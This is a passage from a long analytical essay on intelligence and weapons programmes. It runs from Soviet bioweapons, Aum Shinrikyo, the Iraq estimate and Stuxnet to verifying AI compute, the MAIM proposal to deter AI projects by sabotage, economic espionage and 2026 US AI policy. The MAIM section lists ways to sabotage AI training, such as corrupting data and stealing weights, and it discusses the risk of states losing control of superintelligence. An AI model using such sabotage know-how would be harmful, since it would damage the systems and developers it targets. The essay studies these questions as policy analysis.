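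Pasechnik's account led to a joint British and American visit to Biopreparat in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of its senior managers, defected in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that the programme had broken the treaty. By then the programme had run for about two decades, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. The defence ministry's laboratories remain closed to outsiders. The microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas wrote in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that almost everything known about the programme comes from people who worked in its civilian half, and that even Biopreparat's managers had no access to the highest-level decisions.

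Zilinskas notes that Western agencies also knew very little about Soviet germ warfare before the Second World War. German officers learned about it by questioning prisoners of war, and in 1945 they passed this information, some of it wrong, to the Americans.

### Why nuclear plants are easier to find than laboratories

To make bomb material with centrifuges, a state needs thousands of nearly identical machines, electronics to control their speed, special metals, and a supply of uranium. Few other customers need all of these. A single British sale of high-frequency electronics to Pakistan in 1978 set off the investigations that led to Khan. The plant also takes years to build, and satellites can photograph the large building and its heavy electrical equipment.

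Germ weapons need none of this, because a few cells from a small vial will multiply in an ordinary fermenter, which can also be used to make vaccines. Iraq equipped al-Hakam, its main germ weapons factory, from nominally civilian plants. The US commission estimated in *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* that the anthrax in the 2001 letters could have cost less than $2,500 to make, and the sender needed only envelopes to deliver it.

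Size alone doesn't make a programme visible, however. Biopreparat was enormous, but from the air its buildings looked like the pharmaceutical plants the Soviet Union said they were. A programme is easiest to find when it is large and uses things with few innocent uses. Even then, agencies can fail. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had expected. And it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

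### Aum Shinrikyo before the Tokyo attack

Aum's laboratories were small and hidden, but the sect was big and operated openly. It had thousands of members and a large compound near Mount Fuji, where it built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin. In 1993 it sprayed a liquid containing anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, because the sect had used a harmless vaccine strain. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

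By the end of 1994, the police had found traces of sarin's by-products in soil near Aum's compound, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police planned a raid for 22 March. Aum's leaders learned that a raid was coming and attacked the Tokyo underground on 20 March, killing twelve people and sending more than 5,500 to hospital. The US commission attributed the relatively low death toll to impure sarin and crude methods of spreading it.

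The Japanese authorities therefore had a strong lead almost three months before the attack. Police were wary of investigating a registered religious organisation, and several regional forces held different pieces of the evidence. American agencies could have helped, since Aum bought equipment in the United States and recruited in Russia, but they later told the US Senate that they had not been following the group. Japan needed to act sooner on the evidence it had. Searching the whole population would have added little, because neighbours had already smelled the anthrax and police had found the chemical traces.

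The raids after the attack ended Aum's weapons work. Ordinary police found a great deal once they had a warrant, which weakens the case for giving such investigations to a secret agency.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also believed Iraq had biological weapons, mobile laboratories to make them, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no stockpiles of biological weapons, and no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons.

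The presidential commission examined the error in its *Case Study* of Iraq. Most agencies had based their judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme on its purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges. But the tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

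The analysts treated Iraq's denial as further evidence of guilt and largely set aside the tubes' match with its old rockets, although the match should have counted for far more. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that rockets and centrifuges are equally likely. If tubes for rockets would certainly match the old rockets, while tubes for centrifuges would match them only one time in ten, then learning that they match should cut the chance of centrifuges from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The denial should change almost nothing, because Iraq would have denied making centrifuges either way.

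Nearly all the intelligence on biological weapons came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defence officials did not check him properly, and CIA analysts trusted him because his stories fitted what they already believed. The president's daily briefings added to the problem because, as with the overlapping screens for plotters, a run of articles on the same topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

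The agencies had also learned the wrong lesson from 1991. Because they had once missed a large Iraqi programme, they began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. They had few independent sources after the UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998. US agencies had also used the inspectors' work as cover for spying.

The commission thought the agencies could not have learned the full truth, since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop weapons work. But it thought they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew. Inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 were gathering better evidence, and two weeks before the invasion they told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Its mandate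 did not cover how the government used those judgements, so it could not settle whether leaders who wanted a war had asked too little about the analysts' doubts.

The Soviet and Iraqi errors were opposite, and agencies cannot easily guard against both. An agency that accepts weaker evidence will miss fewer real programmes but report more imaginary ones. Which mistake is worse depends on how the government responds to the report. A false alarm does little harm if the government sends inspectors, but it can lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths if the government invades.

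### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its makers designed it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz. It spread partly through USB sticks, because the plant's control computers had no internet connection. Once it detected the right equipment, it made the centrifuges spin too fast or slowed them almost to a halt, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Security companies found it in 2010. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together, though neither government has acknowledged this.

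Stuxnet was impressive intelligence work, because the attackers had to know Natanz in extraordinary detail to build it, down to how the plant's operators grouped the centrifuges. Its effect on Iran's programme is less certain. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. The institute inferred this partly from counts by international inspectors, who found 4,920 machines enriching uranium at the end of May 2009 and 3,936 that November. But Iran's centrifuges also often broke without sabotage.

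American officials told the *New York Times* that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Both could be right, since Iran might have produced even more without the worm, but nobody can know how much it would have produced. The officials also had an interest in the operation's success.

Iran replaced the machines and expanded its programme. By 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, and it agreed with six world powers to cut them to about 6,100. The United States left that agreement in 2018, Iran began to expand again, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz. The worm had also escaped from the plant and infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world. It did little harm to most of them, but anyone could study how it worked.

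Sabotage of this kind can delay a programme by months, perhaps a year or two. A government can use that time to negotiate, but the sabotage does not remove the knowledge or the wish to try again.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Building a frontier model resembles enriching uranium in that it takes large facilities and equipment that few can make. Developers train the largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can produce, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. It also resembles growing germs, because the same chips can run ordinary products such as a shopping assistant, and the discoveries that make a model better may fit in a short computer file.

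| Part of the project | What outsiders can often observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small sites, and chips spread among ordinary computers |
| Chips | Factory output and legal exports | Smuggled or resold chips |
| Electricity | A site's total consumption | Whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one |
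| Algorithms | Published research | Unpublished improvements |
| Models | Public releases | Models that a company or state uses only internally |

Researchers have begun to work out how states could check one another's AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

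The layers that depend on people need little new technology, while most of the technical layers need years of research. A state can also spy on a rival without the rival's consent. But other countries have to trust the agency's account of what it found, and after the false claims about Iraqi weapons, many might not. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of intelligence work here "unclear". They limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and don't claim that smaller projects would be detected.

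Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than starting with a search for secret data centres. Inspectors can watch the few companies through which the chip supply passes. A covert data centre may be difficult to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites.

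*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval for runs above 10²². Intelligence agencies would work with police to locate existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

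In practice, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one chip would need about 23,000 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips would finish in 23 days and draw about 1.5 megawatts with their cooling, no more than an ordinary factory. Sixteen chips would need four years, which explains the low limit. But the same sixteen chips could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks.

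Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think that power consumption alone would probably not reveal this if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors. One alternative is for the data centre to declare every job it ran. Inspectors then repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and check whether enough unexplained computing time is left for a forbidden run.

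Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 290,000 of them, the remaining 10,000 are too few for a run that needs 23,000. After three months, the unexplained total is 30,000, which is only about 3 per cent of the chip-days available but enough for the operator to have done the run in stages. Operators could also split a run across the unexplained chip-days of several data centres.

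Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A limit that now catches only the largest projects would then miss an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe than chips. Detecting that research is closer to the Soviet case, in which the outside world learned the truth when an insider left.

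### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, without waiting for an agreement, and that knowing this will stop states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

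Their reasoning begins with superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state builds it and loses control of it, everybody is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to disarm or dominate all the others. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases, and the authors think they have the means. The attacks would escalate in stages:

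1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre.
5. The rival threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this situation, and that burying data centres to protect them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep the situation stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities and to let rivals inspect them.

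A threat to wreck a project is milder than a threat to destroy a country, so it has to be much more reliable to deter a government. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 points and would lose 1 point if its project were sabotaged. It will gain on average by trying unless its rivals have more than a 91 per cent chance of stopping it. If they have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 90 per cent chance of disabling it once they notice, their combined chance is only 81 per cent. If the loss were 100 points, as it might be in nuclear deterrence, a chance of just over 9 per cent would be enough. These points are invented, and a government that feared losing control of its own AI would value winning less. Threatening cities or the wider economy would raise the penalty, but it could turn a dispute about AI into a war.

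Much therefore depends on whether rivals would notice in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that observing progress reliably is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic because AI companies protect their secrets badly. They write that spying on most of these companies would take only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging service. They are probably right about the companies' security in 2025, but a state that knew its rivals were ready to attack would have a strong reason to improve it. The spy's agency would also have to keep the flaw from being repaired.

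A false alarm would also be dangerous. An agency that mistook a data centre serving ordinary customers for a bid for dominance would repeat the error over the aluminium tubes, and its government might attack. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. That is a good answer if the inspections work, but the technical methods for them are unfinished, and a state that could inspect its rivals reliably would have much less need for sabotage.

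Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which the proposal describes as an advantage because it conceals the attacker's involvement. But sabotage that looks like an accident gives no warning, so the victim repairs the fault and carries on, as Iran's engineers did for months. A victim that recognises the attack may escalate by retaliating, possibly against the wrong state if it can't tell who was responsible. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. In the Cold War, each side promised to strike back if the other attacked, whereas here a state would have to attack first, in peacetime, to stop something that has not yet hurt anyone.

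For the threat to work, a state must also know which projects will provoke an attack. The proposal's clearest candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors without human help. But AI already helps with this research, and its share can grow a little each month, so there may be no clear moment when the line is crossed. A limit such as 10²⁴ operations is much easier to state, though improved algorithms gradually make it less useful. A vague line encourages rivals to test it, and a very early one would make ordinary commercial models targets.

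Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The original proposal had already compared deterrence with the alternatives, and argued that a voluntary pause would fail without verification, that a national project to win the race would provoke the attacks it describes, and that doing nothing would help terrorists. These are serious objections, but they do not show that the threat of sabotage would work for long. The Iranian case suggests that sabotage would delay a determined state by a year or two at most.

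The proposal also places heavy demands on the agencies that would carry it out. The covert attacks in its second stage include stealing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. An agency that broke into a foreign laboratory to check for danger could also copy the weights and give its own country a free frontier model. The laboratory's owners could not tell whether the agency had come to check for danger or to steal the model.

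## Economic and geopolitical advantage as an intelligence task

Economic espionage is the theft of commercial secrets to benefit a state's own companies. An agency that broke into a foreign AI laboratory and gave a model's weights to a domestic company would be committing it. Most intelligence work on foreign economies is not economic espionage. The distinction matters because governments accused of such theft usually claim, sometimes truthfully, that they were doing a more acceptable kind of intelligence work.

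### Four kinds of economic intelligence

| Activity | Example | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Studying foreign economies | Estimating whether a country will default on its debts | Ministers, central bankers, trade negotiators |
| Exposing bribery and sanctions evasion | Intercepting a bidder's offer of money to a foreign minister | Diplomats, prosecutors, sometimes the foreign government concerned |
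| Protecting domestic firms from theft | Warning a chip maker that an employee works for a foreign service | The firm under attack |
| Stealing secrets for domestic firms | Copying a foreign company's engine design | Its competitors in the agency's own country |

Large states readily admit to most of this, but hardly any admits to stealing secrets for its own firms.

The same intercepted message can serve several of these purposes. Suppose an agency obtains an email in which a foreign aircraft maker tells its sales agent the lowest price it would accept and how much to pay the buyer's minister. An economist could use the price to forecast exports, and an investigator could use the payment to prove bribery. A rival manufacturer would need only the price to win the contract. So a rule against economic espionage has to govern why agencies collect information or who receives it, not only what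 they collect. Outsiders can seldom see the purpose or the recipients.

### How states draw the line

President Barack Obama's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (Presidential Policy Directive 28, 2014) allows American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States and its allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. Under a footnote to this ban, identifying "trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction" does not count as seeking a competitive advantage.

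President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) kept the ban in nearly the same words, without the footnote. It also required a civil liberties official to assess whether each intelligence priority was likely to lead to forbidden collection. The Director of National Intelligence can disagree but must then show the president both views.

The rule is weaker than it appears. It covers only signals intelligence, so it does not apply to an informant the CIA pays to photograph blueprints. A president can change it without asking Congress. It also does not define "national security", a phrase officials increasingly use for the health of whole industries.

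In Britain, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets both GCHQ and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, act in the interests of the country's "economic well-being". That phrase could cover an oil embargo or a run on the pound, but also an export contract, and the Act, unlike the American rule, does not forbid the agencies to help a particular company. Parliament tightened the rule for interception in 2014, and a minister can now approve a warrant on economic grounds only if the matter is also relevant to national security.

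Other states go further. Under Russia's 1996 law on foreign intelligence, one purpose of the work is to help the country's economic development and scientific progress. French law lets the intelligence services use surveillance to defend or promote France's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. China's 2017 intelligence law includes sustainable economic development among the national interests that intelligence work should safeguard. An officer who stole for companies could easily find support in these laws, though none of them openly orders agencies to do so.

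The American position is partly self-interested, since a country whose companies own many of the most valuable secrets gains if everyone agrees not to steal them. It is also practical, because an agency that stole car designs would have to decide whether to give them to Ford or General Motors, and whether a foreign manufacturer with factories in Tennessee should get them too. That problem is smaller where the state owns the companies.

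### The 2015 commitment between the United States and China

In September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. China thereby accepted, at least in words, the distinction that the United States had been urging on it.

Hacking did decline for a time. The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China, reported in 2016 that their successful break-ins had fallen steeply. But the fall began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the announcement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies that May, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on soldiers who hacked for private profit. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

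By late 2018 American officials no longer thought China was honoring its commitment. A senior NSA official said so publicly that November, and in December prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies around the world in association with the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. Most likely, the commitment reinforced a lull that other pressures had started and that lasted two or three years.

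The promise was also narrow. It covered only hacking for commercial gain, so it left out the recruitment of employees and theft for military use. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the ministry, tried to obtain General Electric's designs for lightweight jet engine parts by inviting its engineers to China to give talks. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Most of his scheme relied on persuading people, and jet engines power both airliners and bombers, so China could have argued that it had kept its promise.

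### Bribes, oil and trade talks

In the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2000, James Woolsey, CIA director from 1993 to 1995, defended American spying on European companies. He admitted the spying and said the reason was that Europeans paid bribes to win contracts. He denied that American agencies passed the companies' technology to competitors, and added that most of it was not worth stealing. When the United States found a bribe, he wrote, it complained to the government whose officials were taking the money.

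The best-known case concerned Airbus. According to press reports, the NSA intercepted the company's calls and faxes in 1994 and learned that its agents were offering bribes to a Saudi official. Two American companies, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, won the contract, worth about $6 billion. If Woolsey's account is right, Boeing was given no secret information, but both companies gained as much as they would have if it had been.

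This was not economic espionage under the definition used here, provided the purpose was to stop bribery and the agencies gave the companies nothing. American firms also had a real grievance. In 1977 the United States had made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials, while German companies could still claim such bribes as tax deductions in the 1990s. The public evidence is inconclusive on whether American agencies were equally ready to tell a foreign government about a bribe from an American bidder, which would be a good test of the official motive.

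A European Parliament committee investigated ECHELON, a system that the Five Eyes alliance used to intercept communications worldwide, and concluded in 2001 that the system existed and that American agencies intercepted companies' messages about contracts. It found no proven case in which the agencies had passed the contents to a competitor. The committee was still uneasy about the US Commerce Department's Advocacy Center, which helps American companies win foreign contracts, because American officials had called off a meeting at which the committee hoped to ask about the centre's links with intelligence. The lack of proof is some evidence that the agencies did not pass messages to competitors, but the committee was unlikely to find proof without access to the agencies' files.

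In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo reported that NSA training slides named Petrobras, the national oil company, as a target. The slides, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, showed that the agency was interested in the company's private network but not what it had taken from the network or why. Brazil was about to auction the rights to Libra, a huge offshore oil field, and President Dilma Rousseff said that if the report was true, the motive was economic, not security.

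James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, replied that it was no secret that the United States collected economic and financial intelligence, which could give early warning of a crisis. He said it did not give stolen trade secrets to American companies. The big American oil companies did not bid in the auction, which slightly supports his claim. But Petrobras was under state control, and Biden's later order expressly permits spying on entities that foreign governments control, if the aim is to protect national security. In an economy with large state companies, that could cover a good deal of industry.

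The distinction between spying for the government and spying for companies is hardest to maintain in trade negotiations. In 1995 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had eavesdropped on Japanese officials during talks about car imports and briefed the American negotiators each morning. The intelligence went only to government employees, but a better deal would also have helped three car makers in Detroit, as the companies could have predicted.

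The American rule usefully distinguishes passing a stolen design to Boeing from warning a king that his officials are corrupt. But it cannot keep intelligence from benefiting companies, and people in other countries who lose a contract because of such intelligence have little reason to care about the distinction.

### What the Stasi gained

Countries that are behind technologically have more to gain from theft. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) note in the draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that American industrial spies once travelled around Britain looking for new machines and workers who could run them. The two economists studied the more recent case of East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical intelligence that its informants sent from the West. By luck, the database survived the collapse of the state.

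The records cover 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Glitz and Meyersson used keywords that Stasi staff had given each item, such as "microelectronics", to assign most items to one or more of 16 industries. For each industry, they counted the items that arrived over three years, relative to the industry's output. They then measured how the gap between West and East German productivity (how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital) changed over the next three years. They allowed for each country's patents, for how far behind the industry already was, and for lasting differences between industries.

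Stealing more information was associated with faster catch-up in productivity. In the draft, an increase of one standard deviation (1.4 items per million euros of output) narrowed the productivity gap by about 7 per cent.

The Stasi might have sent its spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson first used only the flow of information expected from informants already in place in 1970, whose placement could not have been influenced by later priorities. They then looked at industries where productive informants had stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. East German spying also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other economies that did not receive the secrets. This is good evidence that the theft itself raised productivity, though with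 16 industries the size of the effect is uncertain.

East Germany's gain from industrial espionage looks modest for the economy as a whole. The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) estimates that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The figure in the draft was about 6 per cent, and an estimate that doubles between versions needs some caution. In the draft's data, East German industry was about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry in 1989. Without the spying, it would have been about 33 per cent as productive on the draft's estimate, or about 30 per cent if the published estimate is applied to the same starting point.

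Electronics was the Stasi's main target, but spying only slowed East Germany's decline in the field. East German electronics firms were about 19 per cent as productive as their western rivals in 1989, and by the draft's estimate the figure would have been 15 per cent without the spying. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered several items in 1988, and that September East Germany displayed a chip of its own, about two years after Japanese companies had begun selling theirs.

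Even so, the programme seems to have been cheap. Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. The Stasi's own estimate was much lower, at more than 1.5 billion East German marks, or roughly 340 million West German marks at the unofficial exchange rate. The last head of its foreign intelligence arm told a parliamentary committee that the whole arm had an annual operating budget of about 31 million marks, in a mix of the two currencies. Even if that budget leaves out most of the true cost, the return was probably high.

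The gains came mainly from the 2.8 per cent of assessed items that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable". Spying also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the western level, presumably because its engineers could understand what they received. This fits the Soviet experience, in which stolen technology often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). But spying displaced East Germany's own research, and industries that received more secrets went on to apply for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure for this reason. Glitz and Meyersson agree that it harmed research but find that the gains were larger, at least until 1989.

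The study does not measure what happened after East German firms lost their informants overnight and had to compete with western companies that had spent decades learning to invent things for themselves. It also leaves out any military benefit, although "military technology" was the second most common keyword in the files. It found no loss of productivity in West Germany, but the two countries' firms hardly competed. A company that steals a design today may well sell the product in the victim's own market, and the victim may then spend less on research.

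A Western embargo on advanced technology, including dual-use goods, drove much of East Germany's technological espionage by making theft relatively attractive. Export controls on AI chips may create the same incentive. Unlike someone who steals a blueprint, someone who steals an AI model needs suitable chips to run it but does not need to understand how its makers built it, so a country far behind could benefit almost at once.

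### How American officials stated the task in 2026

On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe told technology suppliers and officials in Washington that he had made emerging technologies a top priority, alongside China, when he took over the agency, and that this had not changed (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He argued that the nation that best harnesses technology "will determine the global future".

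Ratcliffe said that in conversations with the president's security and economic advisers, people had likened the abilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons". He concluded that the CIA must master the technology better than its adversaries, quickly and without waiting for "a risk-free approach", but he did not propose controls on the models. Buying and approving a new system had often taken the agency three years or more, and he wanted most purchases done within six months. He also described a new office to deal with companies and promised "a sword" and "a shield" against attacks on critical infrastructure.

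The speech covers both tasks, often in the same sentence. Ratcliffe said AI matters for American "strategic advantage" and for "the national security of our people". He did not discuss what an officer should do when the two conflict, and he may well have thought they don't.

Earlier that month, President Trump had issued orders with similar aims in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), seeking a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The military and the intelligence agencies are to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay. They must also ensure that no company can switch off or substantially alter a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool mid-operation, but it could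 also slow a developer that discovered a dangerous fault and wanted to withdraw the model at once.

Trump also ordered the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and two departments to help willing companies guard their models from theft. This help may include sharing warnings about attackers, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff and improving data centre security. The memorandum lists distillation among the dangers. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers, which copies some of the better model's ability without a break-in.

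The protective task and the advantage task mostly overlap here. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards that stop it from helping to make a pathogen, so better security protects the public everywhere and also preserves the American lead. But a warning can reveal commercial secrets. To explain how a Chinese company copied an American model, an agency might have to disclose how the Chinese company trains its own models. That information would help the American company defend itself, but the company could also learn from it.

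The memorandum's order on collecting intelligence is more troubling. The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American "national security, economic security, and strategic competitiveness". A foreign model could threaten American competitiveness merely by being cheaper and better. Studying it would still be lawful, and the memorandum does not repeal the separate order that bans collecting trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage. But it tells the agencies both to study American companies' competitors and to work closely with those companies, without mentioning the ban that is supposed to keep those tasks separate.

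The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, raised a different objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, and it orders work on testing AI systems and keeping them controllable, but it leaves much of the detail to later guidance, some of it classified.

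### Whether a national lead makes the world safer

Ratcliffe and Trump both treat technological leadership as a form of protection, and there is a serious case for this view. A hostile state that was far ahead in AI could disable other countries' defences or force concessions from them. The leader also learns first what a new model can do. Suppose a new model can find flaws in water companies' software that take six months to repair, and attackers will get an equally good model nine months after the leader does. The companies can finish the repairs three months before attackers get that model. If the lead shrinks to three months, attackers will have three months to exploit the flaws before they are repaired. But the lead protects the companies only if the government reports the flaws instead of keeping them for spying.

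A leader can also take precautions without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by neglecting safety. When the teams know one another's abilities, the chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the leader's margin in ability divided by the enmity between the teams. The margin is measured as a fraction of the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Enmity runs from 0, if a team would be as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe.

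With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a safe outcome is 40 per cent. Either doubling the margin or halving the enmity raises it to 80 per cent. Suppose instead that the leading government widens the margin to 0.3 by denying chips to its rival and recruiting the rival's scientists, and that this alarms the rival so much that enmity rises to 1. The chance of a safe outcome then falls to 30 per cent, even though the government's lead has grown.

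The model is very simple, and nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, but it shows why both sides of the argument can be partly right. Other things being equal, a country's existing lead makes the world safer, but its efforts to extend that lead may not.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut corners. Intelligence agencies may therefore add to the danger by uncovering rivals' progress. In at least one case, however, better intelligence removed a false reason for alarm. In early 1960 American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. Satellite photographs then helped to bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25, and the true number was about four.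 The United States still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Much depends on what a government does with its lead. It could use some of the time to test its models longer or to negotiate while it is strong. In 2026 American leaders mostly promised speed, and a government that wants its advantage to be "enduring" may never find a good moment to slow down. Its best argument for hurrying is that China might not slow down either. That risk is real, but Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States.

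A government can also reduce the danger without giving up its lead by helping its rivals handle the technology safely. In 1962 John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's chief lawyer, publicly described new electronic locks that prevented anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. Sharing safety methods for AI is harder, because a technique that makes a model obey its operators more reliably also makes it a better product and possibly a better weapon. Trump's memorandum requires the State Department to share what the agencies learn about foreign AI with allies and partners, but it has no comparable instruction for sharing safety methods with China.

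## Breaking and protecting codes in one agency

The conflict between the two tasks is oldest and best documented in codebreaking. Before the 1970s, a flaw in an adversary's cipher seldom endangered the agency's own public, because governments used their own cipher machines and few private citizens encrypted anything. Then banks and companies began to need encryption, and the public and the agency's targets gradually came to use the same ciphers and software.

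An agency that both breaks and protects codes would prefer a flaw that only it can use. American officials call this "nobody but us", or NOBUS. The NSA and its partners have tried to get such an advantage by using superior computing power, by rigging machines sold to foreigners, allegedly by hiding a secret key in a public standard, and by keeping quiet about a mistake in Windows.

### The Data Encryption Standard

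In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked the public for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted one that grew out of its work on cash machines. The NSA helped evaluate it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outside scientists suspected a hidden weakness, partly because IBM would not fully explain how it had designed the cipher's eight lookup tables, known as S-boxes.

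The tables' secret design turned out to make the cipher stronger. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM had built the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis. In this method, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The key alters both messages identically as they enter a table, so its effect cancels out when the attacker compares them. If certain input differences often produce particular output differences, the attacker can follow a likely pattern through the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling and eventually deduce the key.

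IBM chose tables in which any given change to the input produces any particular change to the output at most a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a pattern that must hold across 20 of them will do so at most about once in a trillion attempts. The attack that outside researchers eventually published needed about a million gigabytes of messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the target's machine.

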